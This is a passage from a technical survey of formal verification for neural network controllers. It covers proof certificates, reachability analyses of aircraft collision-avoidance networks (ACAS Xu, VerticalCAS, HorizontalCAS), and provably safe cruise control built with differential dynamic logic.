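In the example, $x = 1.0001$ now counts as incorrect. The new rule does not entirely remove the rounding problem, because the organizers' run also uses floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the border could change category with different software or hardware. The same applies to a controller that runs on different hardware in an aircraft.

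### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier need not be trusted if it produces a certificate, a record of its proof that a separate and much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) builds on a version of Marabou that produces such certificates.

The small network from the Reluplex example shows what a certificate contains. The network computes $y = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and the property is that $y$ never reaches 1.5. As before, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the units' values before the max operation, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their outputs. The verifier splits on the first unit.

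If the first unit is on, then $x \ge 0$ and the second unit outputs 0. The certificate for this case instructs the checker to add three equations:

$$(a_1 + a_2 - y) + (z_1 - a_1) + (x - z_1) = x + a_2 - y = 0.$$

But $x$ is at most 1, $a_2$ is at most 0, and a violation would require $y \ge 1.5$. The sum is therefore at most 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and cannot equal 0. If the first unit is off, a similar sum gives $a_1 - x - y = 0$, whose left-hand side is again at most −0.5, so neither case allows a violation.

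The multipliers of the equations, here all equal to 1, are called Farkas coefficients. By Farkas' lemma, suitable coefficients exist exactly when a set of linear constraints has no solution. In general, they combine the equations into $\sum_i c_i v_i = 0$, where each variable $v_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, and the checker confirms that

$$\sum_{c_i > 0} c_i u_i + \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i l_i < 0.$$

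A full certificate contains the tree of splits, a vector of Farkas coefficients for every leaf (a case that the verifier did not split further), and lemmas. A lemma is a bound that follows from a ReLU constraint, such as $a_2 \le 0$ above, and has its own short proof. The checker confirms that each split covers both states of a unit, that each lemma follows from earlier bounds, and that the sum at every leaf is negative. It does not have to repeat the search or run the simplex method.

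A valid certificate therefore rules out a wrong proof caused by the verifier's bugs or rounding, if the checker is correct and the equations describe the right network. It does not cover rounding in the deployed network, so the one-unit network above would have a valid certificate even though it outputs 0 instead of $x$.

### What certificates cost on ACAS Xu

Certificates can be very large because the verifier records every lemma as it goes, including many that the final proof does not need. Isac and colleagues tested ways to remove the unneeded lemmas on 180 queries, covering properties 1 to 4 for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

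Their basic method, dependency analysis, starts from each leaf, traces which lemmas supplied the bounds in its sum and which lemmas those depended on, and deletes the rest. A further step uses the slack in the sums to remove more lemmas. Suppose the property in the small example were that $y$ never reaches 2.5. With the first unit on, the sum would be at most −1.5. Without the lemma, $a_2$ could reach 1 and the sum could rise to −0.5, which is still negative, so the lemma is unnecessary. With the original threshold of 1.5, the sum could rise to 0.5, so the lemma has to stay.

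Two orders for removing lemmas were tried in this step, one starting with the lemmas that affect the sum least and the other with those that depend on the most other lemmas.

| Method | Average proof size (vectors) | Average verification time | Average checking time | Queries finished, of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimization | 302,021 | 266 s | 66 s | 123 |
| Dependency analysis | 59,231 | 300 s | 8.7 s | 151 |
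| With slack, smallest effect first | 52,890 | 295 s | 7.8 s | 148 |
| With slack, most dependencies first | 53,145 | 288 s | 8.2 s | 140 |

Averaged over only the queries that every method finished, the smallest proofs were 82% smaller than the originals and took 88% less time to check, while verification took 11% longer. The 11% includes only the time added by minimization, because the original version already produced proofs.

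Most of the benefit came from dependency analysis. Without minimization, 57 queries exhausted the 16 GB of memory, but none did with dependency analysis, although 29 reached the five-hour time limit. The slack step made proofs even smaller, but fewer queries finished.

Checking proofs can take up much of the total time. On a set of image classifiers, unminimized proofs took an average of 27 minutes to check, compared with 21 minutes for verification. Minimizing the proofs cut checking time to 4.4 minutes but increased verification time by 24%.

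Verifiers that produce proofs are also far behind the fastest verifiers. According to the 2026 competition results, 135 of the 180 ACAS Xu properties in this test are true. Marabou with dependency analysis proved 107 of them, given up to five hours for each on one processor, while α,β-CROWN proved all 135 within 116 seconds each on more powerful hardware.

The competition does not require certificates, and Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal. The descriptions of the top three tools, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT, mention no certificates for proved properties. NeuralSAT's developers, whose tool came fourth, have published a method for generating and checking proofs, but their competition entry's description does not mention it. For nearly all the fast results on ACAS Xu, the evidence of correctness is therefore the agreement between tools.

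## Following encounters through time

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can prove which advisories a network gives in some region, but a near mid-air collision (NMAC) comes at the end of a sequence of advisories. Most closed-loop methods therefore compute, second by second, the reachable set, which contains every state an encounter can get into, and check whether it includes an NMAC.

### Cells, advisories and successors

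Julian and Kochenderfer did this for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, their two open systems modelled on early ACAS X. They divided the state space into box-shaped cells and used the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory that the network can give in each cell. If the border between "climb" and "descend" runs through a cell, they assign both advisories to the cell and assume that either can occur anywhere in it.

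The program then follows the encounters forward:

1. It marks every cell in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell and each of its advisories, it computes a region that contains every state the aircraft can be in one second later.
3. It marks all the cells that overlap these regions. They form the reachable set for the next second.
4. If a marked cell contains an NMAC, the proof fails. If the set is the same as one second earlier, the proof is complete. Otherwise the program returns to step 2.

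For VerticalCAS, step 2 takes only a little arithmetic. Let $h$ be the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, $v$ the ownship's vertical rate and $a$ its acceleration. If the intruder flies level, then one second later

$$h' = h - v - \tfrac{1}{2}a, \qquad v' = v + a.$$

Suppose a cell has $h$ between 200 and 210 ft and $v$ between 0 and 5 ft/s, and a descend advisory keeps $a$ between −14.2 and −10.2 ft/s². Then $h'$ lies between 200.1 and 217.1 ft, and $v'$ between −14.2 and −5.2 ft/s. Some combinations in this box are impossible. For example, $h'$ reaches 217.1 only in the hardest descent, when $v'$ is −14.2, so it cannot occur with a $v'$ of −5.2. To exclude such combinations, Julian and Kochenderfer use the sum $2h' + v' = 2h - v$, in which the acceleration cancels. For this cell, the sum must lie between 395 and 420, but the impossible pair gives 429.

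The approximations in this procedure only add states to the reachable set. If the enlarged set contains no NMAC, the real system has none either, as long as the aircraft move within the assumed limits. If it contains one, the NMAC may be real or may come from the approximation.

### Why a fixed set proves safety for all later time

The countdown τ stops at zero, when the aircraft may have lost horizontal separation, but the danger may continue. The intruder could be flying in the same direction and at the same speed as the ownship, leaving only vertical separation to keep them apart. The analysis therefore has to continue after τ reaches zero, with no obvious time to stop.

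A set that no longer changes solves this problem. From τ = 0 onward, the program applies the same rule $F$ every second, so $R_{t+1} = F(R_t)$. If $R_{t+1} = R_t$, then

$$R_{t+2} = F(R_{t+1}) = F(R_t) = R_{t+1},$$

and every later set is the same too. If this set contains no NMAC, none can ever happen. The aircraft keep moving, but they never leave the set. It is an invariant, like the safe regions in the KeYmaera proofs, except that a program found it by repeated calculation.

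The sets could also repeat in a cycle, in which case every set in the cycle would need checking. In all of the collision-avoidance experiments, the sequence settled on a single set.

### VerticalCAS: safe with a level intruder

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer used 653,600 cells (380 altitude segments × 43 vertical-rate segments × 40 seconds of countdown). They made the cells thinner near the intruder's altitude, where small errors matter most. ReluVal checked every advisory in every network and cell, which took 52.5 million queries and 5.54 CPU-hours. At every step, the program also added the cells at the highest and lowest altitudes, because an intruder could appear from above or below with less than 40 seconds left.

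A reachability analysis treats every possible acceleration the same, however unlikely it is, so Julian and Kochenderfer began with narrow limits: up to 3 ft/s² in either direction under "clear of conflict", exactly 12.2 ft/s² for a first climb or descend advisory, and exactly 13.4 ft/s² for a strengthened one. They then widened each limit by a slack δ in both directions, increasing δ until the proof failed.

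| Slack δ (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation at τ = 0 (ft) | Smallest separation in the final set (ft) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 | Safe |
| 1 | 375 | 530 | Safe |
| 2 | 215 | 510 | Safe |
| 3 | 200 | 510 | Safe |
| 4 | 113 | 420 | Safe |
| 5 | 101 | 420 | Safe |
| 6 | 12 | – | Not proved |

With no slack, the set stopped changing 29 seconds after τ = 0. At δ = 5, the proof covers first climb accelerations from 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², a wider range than the 8.33 to 16.2 ft/s² in the Markov decision process (MDP) behind the table. But the proof allows only 8 ft/s² under "clear of conflict", compared with 10.7 in the MDP, and it assumes the intruder always flies level, while the MDP allows it to accelerate vertically at up to g/8. The margin at δ = 5 is only 1 ft above the required 100 ft.

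These results assume the pilot responds at once. To model a delay, the program lets the pilot follow any advisory from the last three seconds and tracks which recent advisories could have led to each cell. With this delay, NMACs became reachable even without slack. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier climb advisory. The ownship climbs past the intruder, and the network may then switch its advisory to "climb", but the pilot again responds too late. This can repeat until the aircraft collide.

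The repair was a rule outside the network that allows one reversal and replaces a second reversal with the previous advisory. With this rule, the analysis proved the system safe for the three-second delay. The proof therefore applies only to the network and the rule together.

### HorizontalCAS: a narrower proof

Turning flight was harder to analyze because bounds on the intruder's distance and bearing became too loose when the ownship turned. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore trained networks that take the intruder's x and y coordinates instead. The analysis used 74.1 million cells, with the intruder's heading divided into 360 one-degree segments. It required 14.8 billion ReluVal queries and 227 CPU-hours.

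With no slack, the intruder flies exactly straight, and so does the ownship under "clear of conflict". Weak turns are exactly 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns 3.5. The aircraft then stay at least 1,046 ft apart horizontally once τ reaches zero, and the reachable set settles 115 seconds later. The analysis checks positions once a second, but at these speeds the aircraft close by at most 385 ft in that time, so they cannot get within 500 ft of each other between checks.

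The proof failed in several less favorable cases:

- **Variable turn rates.** Even a small slack made an NMAC reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerting, computed a new table and trained new networks on it. These were safe with a slack of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often. The original MDP lets the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second.
- **Sensor error.** An error of up to 5% in the intruder's position made ReluVal's work take about a hundred times longer, and the proof failed. In many cells the network could advise both "strong left" and "strong right" whatever the previous advisory had been, so it could keep reversing. Julian and Kochenderfer suggested penalizing or limiting reversals, but report no proof with this change.
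- **An equally fast intruder.** The proof worked for an intruder at 185 ft/s and an ownship at 200, but not for equal speeds. The approximation let the intruder creep closer than it really could. A real NMAC may also be possible, since an equally agile intruder can chase the ownship.

They also tested how late the system can start. This matters, for example, when there are several intruders and the ownship may have to ignore one while it avoids another. The proof succeeded if the intruder started outside a circle that reached 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship and 2,000 ft behind it, but failed if the circle reached only 10,000 ft ahead.

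### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran analyzed the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks that Reluplex had checked open-loop. They searched backward from the collision and rounded the networks' inputs, which made the networks much simpler to analyze. Other researchers had already used rounding for open-loop properties.

The rounding, or quantization, applies to the state of the two aircraft. At first, the program used position squares of 500 ft, speed bands of 100 ft/s and heading steps of 1.5 degrees. The network receives the midpoint of the cell that contains the true state, so its advisory is constant over the cell, as in a nearest-neighbor table. The program can find that advisory by running the network once, without reasoning about ReLU units, so the method works for a network of any size or type if it has few inputs.

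The analysis makes conditions easy for the controller:

- The sensors are exact.
- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory immediately and exactly, at 1.5 degrees per second for weak turns and 3 for strong ones. Under "clear of conflict" it flies straight.
- The aircraft are either at the same altitude throughout, or τ counts down to zero and the NMAC can happen only then.

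Speeds cover the networks' full training range, 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the ownship and 0 to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder. Encounters begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, outside the system's range. Like the 2019 analysis, this one checks for an NMAC only once a second.

Since only relative positions matter, the program can place the intruder at the origin, flying east, at the moment of collision. The ownship is then somewhere in a circle of radius 500 ft, which four position squares cover. Combining these squares with 11 ownship speed bands, 12 intruder speed bands, 240 headings, five previous advisories and the two altitude cases gives 1,267,200 starting sets for the backward search.

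Suppose the last advisory in one of them was "strong right". The program moves the set one second back along a strong right turn. For a fixed turn rate, the motion is linear in the positions and velocities, so a star set can represent the earlier states exactly. The program then runs the networks on every rounded state in the earlier set. It keeps the parts where they output "strong right", since the encounter could have passed through them, and discards the rest. The search continues back from the parts it keeps. If the program ends up discarding every branch, no encounter leads to this collision. If a branch gets back beyond 60,760 ft, the quantized system has an unsafe encounter.

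Such an encounter might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran ran the original networks without rounding from one of its starting points. If the aircraft stayed apart, they halved the rounding steps in turn and searched again. They proved that this process eventually either shows a quantized system to be safe or finds an NMAC in the original system. They argued that if every state in a small ball of starting states leads to a collision through the same advisories, the ball ends in a region of collision states with nonzero volume, and a fine enough grid has a cell entirely inside that region.

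An NMAC found this way therefore occurs with the original networks in the simulated model, but a proof of safety applies only to the version with rounded inputs.

### Four encounters that end in an NMAC

The search found the first real counterexamples in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail:

| | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Altitude | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
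| A | 140 | 1,113 | Same throughout | 309 ft apart after 58 s |
| B | 114 | 1,100 | Same throughout | 254 ft apart after 61 s |
| C | 964 | 1,198 | Vertical separation lost after 75 s | 498.5 ft apart at that moment |
| D | 111 | 390 | Same throughout | NMAC at the end of a 159-second trace |

In encounter A, the system advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, and the aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range, and therefore an earlier turn, might help. But a strong turn in either direction, begun at the same moment as the weak one and held, would have kept the ownship in a circle more than 2,000 ft from the intruder's straight path. The system therefore had enough time to prevent the collision but gave the wrong sequence of advisories.

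Encounter B is the most worrying because the system causes the collision. The intruder comes from behind, and if both aircraft had flown straight, they would have passed more than 4,000 ft apart. Instead, the system begins a right turn when they are about 54,500 ft apart and brings the ownship back into the intruder's path. Safety studies usually compare the number of NMACs with and without a system, so a system can do well in them and still cause collisions like this one.

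In encounter C, the aircraft fall short of the 500 ft separation limit by only 1.5 ft, and the ownship would apparently have been safe if the system had stopped advising a right turn in the last few seconds. In encounter D, the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the intruder's bearing passes directly behind the ownship, where it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The network's input therefore changes sharply even though the intruder has barely moved relative to the ownship. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause of the NMAC.

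Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each altitude case under the same ideal conditions. Batches averaged 17 NMACs when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the countdown also had to reach zero at the right moment. In the NMACs of this second kind, the fastest ownship flew at 343 ft/s, far slower than the 964 ft/s in encounter C.

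Since many failures involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran also restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and proved the quantized system safe in that range. The proof took about 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. Encounter C comes from the next band down, 950 to 1,000 ft/s. The one-second checks weaken the safety proof considerably. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s each cross the 1,000 ft wide danger zone in less than half a second, so an NMAC could occur between checks.

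### Why "safe" in 2019 and "unsafe" in 2022 are compatible

The two studies analyzed different systems. Julian and Kochenderfer used small HorizontalCAS networks that they had trained themselves, with 125 hidden units each. Bak and Tran used older prototypes that have 300 hidden units each and cover a wider range of distances.

The speeds matter even more. The HorizontalCAS proof covers one pair of speeds, with the intruder slightly slower than the ownship. In all four unsafe encounters, the intruder is 1.2 to almost 10 times as fast as the ownship. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds of the unsafe prototype at the HorizontalCAS values of 200 and 185 ft/s, they also proved its quantized version safe, in about a minute.

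The 2022 result confirms that networks can satisfy most of the ten Reluplex properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision, even under perfect conditions. It does not show that the ACAS Xu system in the published standards is unsafe, because the networks it tested were an early attempt to compress an early table.

### Bounding the probability of an NMAC

Because a forward analysis has to count even the least likely accelerations, it can prove safety only under narrow limits on the motion. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, compute an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC instead. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.)

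Their method combines the cells of the 2019 analysis with the probabilistic model checking that von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied to a table. Let $A_c$ be the advisories possible in cell $c$. Each advisory has a few possible outcomes, such as a weak or a strong pilot response, and outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and leads to some cell in the set $C_i$. The limit for the cell is then

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i} P(c'),$$

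with $P = 1$ for cells that contain an NMAC.

Both maximums make the result pessimistic. Suppose an advisory has two outcomes. One has probability 0.7 and leads to cells with risks of 0.01 and 0.05, and the other has probability 0.3 and leads to cells with risks of 0.1 and 0.2. The program calculates the advisory's risk as 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.095, although the true risk from some points in the cell may be as low as 0.037. If the cell has a second possible advisory with a risk of 0.04, the program still assigns the cell 0.095, the larger of the two.

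Smaller cells reduce both errors. The program starts with one large cell and splits any cell where more than one advisory is possible. Before it calls ReluVal, it runs the network at the corners of the cell, and if they give different advisories, it can split the cell without the call. Dividing the whole state space this way took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated 4.4 hours for a uniform grid of the smallest cells. Later, while it computes the probabilities, the program also splits cells whose possible successors have very different risks.

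Katz and colleagues first tried this on a reduced problem in which the intruder descends at 90 ft/s. The table gives the highest limit for any encounter that starts 40 seconds before loss of horizontal separation:

| Where the program splits cells | Number of cells | Time | Limit on NMAC probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at borders between advisories | 340,000 | 2.6 minutes | 1.0 |
| Also where successor risks differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9.4 minutes | 0.372 |
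| Also where they differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 0.0305 |
| Also where the advisories' risks differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 1.8 hours | 0.0268 |

A limit of 1.0 is correct but useless. The controller was the same in every row, so all of the improvement came from a finer analysis.

For the full problem, with networks that take the intruder's vertical rate as an input, the limit was 0.0605, and computing it took about 10 days on nine processor cores. This limit is much higher than the probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from simulation, but it applies to the worst starting state, not to an average over realistic encounters. It also assumes a severe pilot model, in which the pilot responds one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. For two aircraft in level flight, the limit was 0.0473, which stayed fairly close to Monte Carlo estimates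 for the same model.

The result gives up certainty to model motion more realistically. The intruder can accelerate at g/8 up or down, which the 2019 VerticalCAS proof did not allow. But the 6% limit depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in the model, and it is far too high to certify a safety system. The method was useful during development, when it exposed an error in the bounds used to generate the networks.

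### How over-approximation error builds up

A loose bound is a minor problem in a single query, but in a closed-loop analysis the looseness accumulates because the output of each step is the input to the next. This looseness has three main sources.

One source of error is rounding outward to whole cells. Suppose the altitude difference grows by 30 ft per second and the cells are 50 ft thick. A set that fills the cell from 0 to 50 ft moves to 30–80 ft, which overlaps two cells, so the program marks everything from 0 to 100 ft. After ten seconds, the true range is 300–350 ft, but the marked cells extend from 0 to 550 ft. In the equal-speed test of HorizontalCAS, such errors let the intruder approach faster than it could in reality.

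The shape used to store the sets can also make them too large. Suppose a program stores each set as an upright box, and the true set is a square that rotates by 45 degrees at every step. Each new box must contain the last one after it rotates, so it has to be about 1.41 times as wide. After eight steps, the square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. Reachability researchers call this the wrapping effect, and it is a particular problem for turning aircraft.

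The most damaging source of overestimation is often the loss of the connection between the state and the controller's response. Consider a controller that halves an error $x$ every step by applying the correction $u = -0.5x$. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A program that stores only these two ranges computes that $x + u$ can be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5, because it combines the largest error with a correction meant for the opposite error. After ten steps, the computed range is ±58 while the true range is about ±0.001, so a controller that works well can look unstable.

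*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls an analysis concrete if it keeps only a box after each step, and symbolic if it keeps formulas in terms of the initial state. In the example, a symbolic analysis stores $u = -0.5x$, finds that $x + u = 0.5x$ and gets the exact answer. Over many steps, its formulas also need approximations for the network and the motion, so it is slower and not always exact.

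A backward search such as Bak and Tran's avoids most of this error because it represents the motion exactly and rounds only the network's inputs. It requires motion that is easy to reverse and few enough state variables to enumerate.

### What closed-loop tools handled in 2025 and 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. One category covers systems with neural network controllers and, unlike VNN-COMP, does not rank the entrants. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four of those tools on the same benchmarks and found the set of solved problems essentially unchanged. Some tools got faster, including JuliaReach, which needed 14 minutes instead of 40 for a double pendulum.

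One benchmark is a version of VerticalCAS, with a much smaller task than the 2019 proof. The intruder starts between 129 and 133 ft below the ownship, which descends at one of four fixed rates, and the tools follow the encounter for 10 seconds. The pilot is supposed to have a choice of accelerations, but the tools fix the choice in advance, either always the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The results for three of the tools on this and some other benchmarks were:

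| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, middle acceleration (4 cases) | 2 proved, 2 refuted | 2 proved, 2 refuted | 2 proved, 2 refuted |
| VerticalCAS, worst acceleration (4 cases) | 1 proved, 3 refuted | 1 proved, 3 refuted | – |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 58 min | Undecided |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | Proved in 6.9 min | Proved in 2.2 min | Undecided |
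| Same robot, training for robustness | Proved in 2.3 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | – | Undecided |

Each VerticalCAS case took less than half a second. The benchmark tests only vertical separation and ends at least 15 seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation, so the refuted cases are not real NMACs. VerticalCAS switches between nine networks. CORA and JuliaReach do not support this switching, so their developers wrote special programs for it.

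On the robot benchmark, CORA was about 180 times faster with the controller trained for robustness. On the docking benchmark, CORA's simulations look stable, but errors grow and its computed set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety condition, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach proved the property with the range of starting speeds halved.

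A tool's verdict depends on how it models the system. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as adjusting its output continuously, whereas in the benchmark the network updates it at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, immrax found a violation and the other three tools proved the property. Both results can be correct because they apply to different systems.

The competition's controllers have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Open-loop verifiers handle far larger networks. Akinwande and colleagues try to close this gap with CLIPPER, a tool from September 2026 that applies the methods of open-loop verifiers to the whole loop. It copies the network and the equations of motion once for each time step, joins the copies into one graph, and computes linear bounds through the entire graph. Where the bounds are too loose, it can split a unit of the network, as β-CROWN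 does, or the range of a state variable at any time step.

They tested it on 12 tasks from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time steps. CLIPPER solved 10, CORA 8 and immrax 7. For four of the tasks the property is false, so "solved" there means only that the tool computed the reachable sets. On a task where a rotating arm has to stabilize a cart, CLIPPER took 0.7 seconds, while OvertPoly, an earlier tool based on mixed-integer optimization, took more than nine minutes. CORA was faster on three tasks with vehicles that turn, probably because its zonotopes can rotate with the set while CLIPPER stores boxes. Neither CLIPPER nor CORA solved the docking task or the discrete-time version of the quadrotor, and the tests did not include VerticalCAS.

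## Safety proofs without a time limit

Most closed-loop tools analyze a system over a fixed time, but cruise control must be safe however long the trip lasts. Julian and Kochenderfer's 2019 proof for VerticalCAS had no time limit, but in other systems the computed reachable set may keep growing instead of converging.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid simulating the loop. Their method, VerSAILLE, has three steps:

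1. A person writes a control envelope, which lists the actions a controller may take in each state, and proves that every controller that stays within it is safe forever. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, the language of the ACAS X safe regions.
2. An existing technique called ModelPlex derives a formula from the envelope. The formula relates a state to an action and is true only if the envelope permits that action. (Engineers can also use such formulas as runtime monitors.)
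3. A verifier checks the network open-loop. For every state in the envelope's invariant, the network's action must satisfy the formula.

The safety proof then carries over by induction. The system starts in the invariant, and the network picks an action that the envelope allows. The envelope's proof guarantees that the system stays safe and is still in the invariant at the next decision, where the same argument applies. The verifier does not have to compute the system's trajectory, because the first step already covers the motion.

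### Cruise control in symbols

A car follows another car that drives at constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap between them, $v$ the rate at which the gap changes (negative when it is closing) and $a$ the acceleration that the controller chooses, so that

$$p' = v, \qquad v' = a.$$

Full braking is $a = B$, and the controller makes a new decision at least every $T$ seconds. (The signs follow the detailed formulas in the paper's appendix. Its main text gives $a$ the opposite sign.)

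If the gap is closing and the car brakes fully, the gap shrinks by another $v^2/(2B)$ before it stops closing. The invariant is therefore

$$p > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 2Bp > v^2.$$

(The paper prints $\ge$ in the second condition, which would let the gap shrink to exactly zero.) The envelope always permits full braking. It permits a weaker action $a$ only if full braking will still be enough $T$ seconds later:

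$$2B\left(p + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2\right) > (v + aT)^2.$$

The bracket on the left is the gap after $T$ seconds, and the right-hand side is the square of the closing speed at that time. A further condition excludes actions that would let the gap close and reopen between two decisions.

Teuber and colleagues set $B = 100$ and $T = 0.1$. If $p = 10$ and $v = -40$, the state is in the invariant, since 2,000 is greater than 1,600. With $a = 0$, the left-hand side is 200 × (10 − 4) = 1,200 and the right-hand side is still 1,600, so the car may not coast. Solving the inequality for $a$ shows that the envelope permits any braking stronger than about 47, roughly half of full braking. A network can output any value in that range, for instance one that makes the ride more comfortable.

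The verifier searches for a state in the invariant where the network's output $a = g(p,v)$ breaks the envelope's conditions. Teuber and colleagues limit the search to the values that the network was trained on, which are gaps up to 100 and speeds between −200 and 200. If the verifier finds no such state, the car never hits the one in front as long as the gap and speed stay within these ranges.

### Mosaic: from polynomials to linear queries

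The conditions contain $v^2$ and $a^2$ because an object under constant acceleration covers a distance that depends on the square of the time. Conditions for most moving systems are polynomial for the same reason. Standard network verifiers accept only linear inequalities in a fixed form, with one region of inputs and a list of forbidden outputs. ModelPlex formulas, however, combine many conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

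Teuber and colleagues bridge the gap with a procedure called Mosaic, which they implemented in a tool named N³V:

1. **Approximate.** The program adds linear conditions that are slightly stricter or slightly looser than each polynomial one, and keeps the original alongside them.
2. **Divide.** It cuts the input space into regions that do not overlap, like the tiles of a mosaic, and writes one linear query in the standard form for each region.
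3. **Search.** The verifier nnenum, which uses star sets, lists every part of each region where the network might violate the linear conditions. In each part the network reduces to a single linear formula.
4. **Filter.** The solver Z3 puts that linear formula into the original polynomial conditions and checks whether a real violation exists.

For example, suppose that $v$ lies between 0 and 100 and the condition is $p \ge v^2/200$. A gap of at least 50 is enough for any $v$ above 50, and a gap of at least 12.5 is enough for any other $v$. These two linear conditions are safe but stricter than necessary. At $v = 60$ and $p = 30$, the true condition holds because $60^2/200 = 18$, but the linear version requires a gap of 50. The search may therefore report a false violation, which the filter removes.

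Mosaic is sound because the linear queries together cover every possible violation, and the filter discards a candidate only after checking it against the exact conditions. It is complete because a ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, and an algorithm can always decide polynomial conditions over the real numbers. Such algorithms become very slow with many variables, but the filter only has to handle the network's inputs (two in the cruise control example), however many units the network has. Both guarantees assume that the programs Mosaic relies on work correctly, which is a concern because nnenum gave some incorrect results in the 2026 competition.

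The division into regions also saves much work. For one of the collision-avoidance networks, the formula allows up to 39 trillion combinations of linear conditions, which Mosaic covered with about 19,000 queries.

### An unsafe cruise control and its repair

Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise control network with four layers of 64 ReLU units. N³V took 87 seconds to show that the network was unsafe. Its output was a forbidden action in about 3% of the states, and a simulation started from one of these states ended in a crash. They then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the practice runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds, N³V proved the network safe except at gaps below 0.08, where a simple emergency brake can take over.

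General solvers could not replace Mosaic on these networks. dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT reached the 12-hour limit, Mathematica ran out of memory, and Z3 and its variant Z3++ stopped without an answer.

The comparison with closed-loop tools ran four entrants from ARCH-COMP 2022 on 0.009% of the states that N³V covers. NNV took almost 12 minutes to prove the system safe for 0.1 seconds. CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR proved nothing in any configuration tried. N³V covered the whole state space in 124 seconds, and its guarantee has no time limit.

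The comparison was uneven, because N³V started from an envelope that a person had already proved safe, while the other tools had to analyze the motion themselves. Teuber and colleagues therefore also tried to use NNV to prove that the system never leaves the invariant. NNV cannot represent the invariant's curved border, so they had to leave out a strip of states next to it. With one choice of settings, NNV then "verified" both the repaired network and the original, which causes crashes. The omitted strip contains the most dangerous states, where the car has almost no room left to brake.

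### Vertical collision avoidance

Jeannin and colleagues had already supplied an envelope for aircraft in their proofs about ACAS X. Teuber and colleagues used it to check VerticalCAS networks with six hidden layers of 45 units each. Their check covered every state with a level intruder up to 8,000 ft above or below, an ownship vertical rate of up to 100 ft/s, and 6 to 40 seconds left before a possible NMAC.

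| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | Time to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 22 min |
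| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 32 min |

Developers can use the regions as a complete list of places to retrain or to cover with a backup controller. The number of regions does not measure how much of the state space is unsafe, because regions differ in size.

In one counterexample, the ownship has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min, and the network reverses this to a descent of at least 1,500 ft/min. An avoidable NMAC follows six seconds later. Four of the other five level-flight examples in the paper are also reversals. The rule that Julian and Kochenderfer added to their system in 2019 might not prevent them, because it blocks only a second reversal.

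Completeness mattered in practice for "do not climb" because the linear approximations alone produced false alarms for this network, and only the exact filter removed them.

The two "safe" results do not rule out a missing alert, because the check ignores every state in which the network outputs "clear of conflict". They also apply only to an intruder in level flight. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

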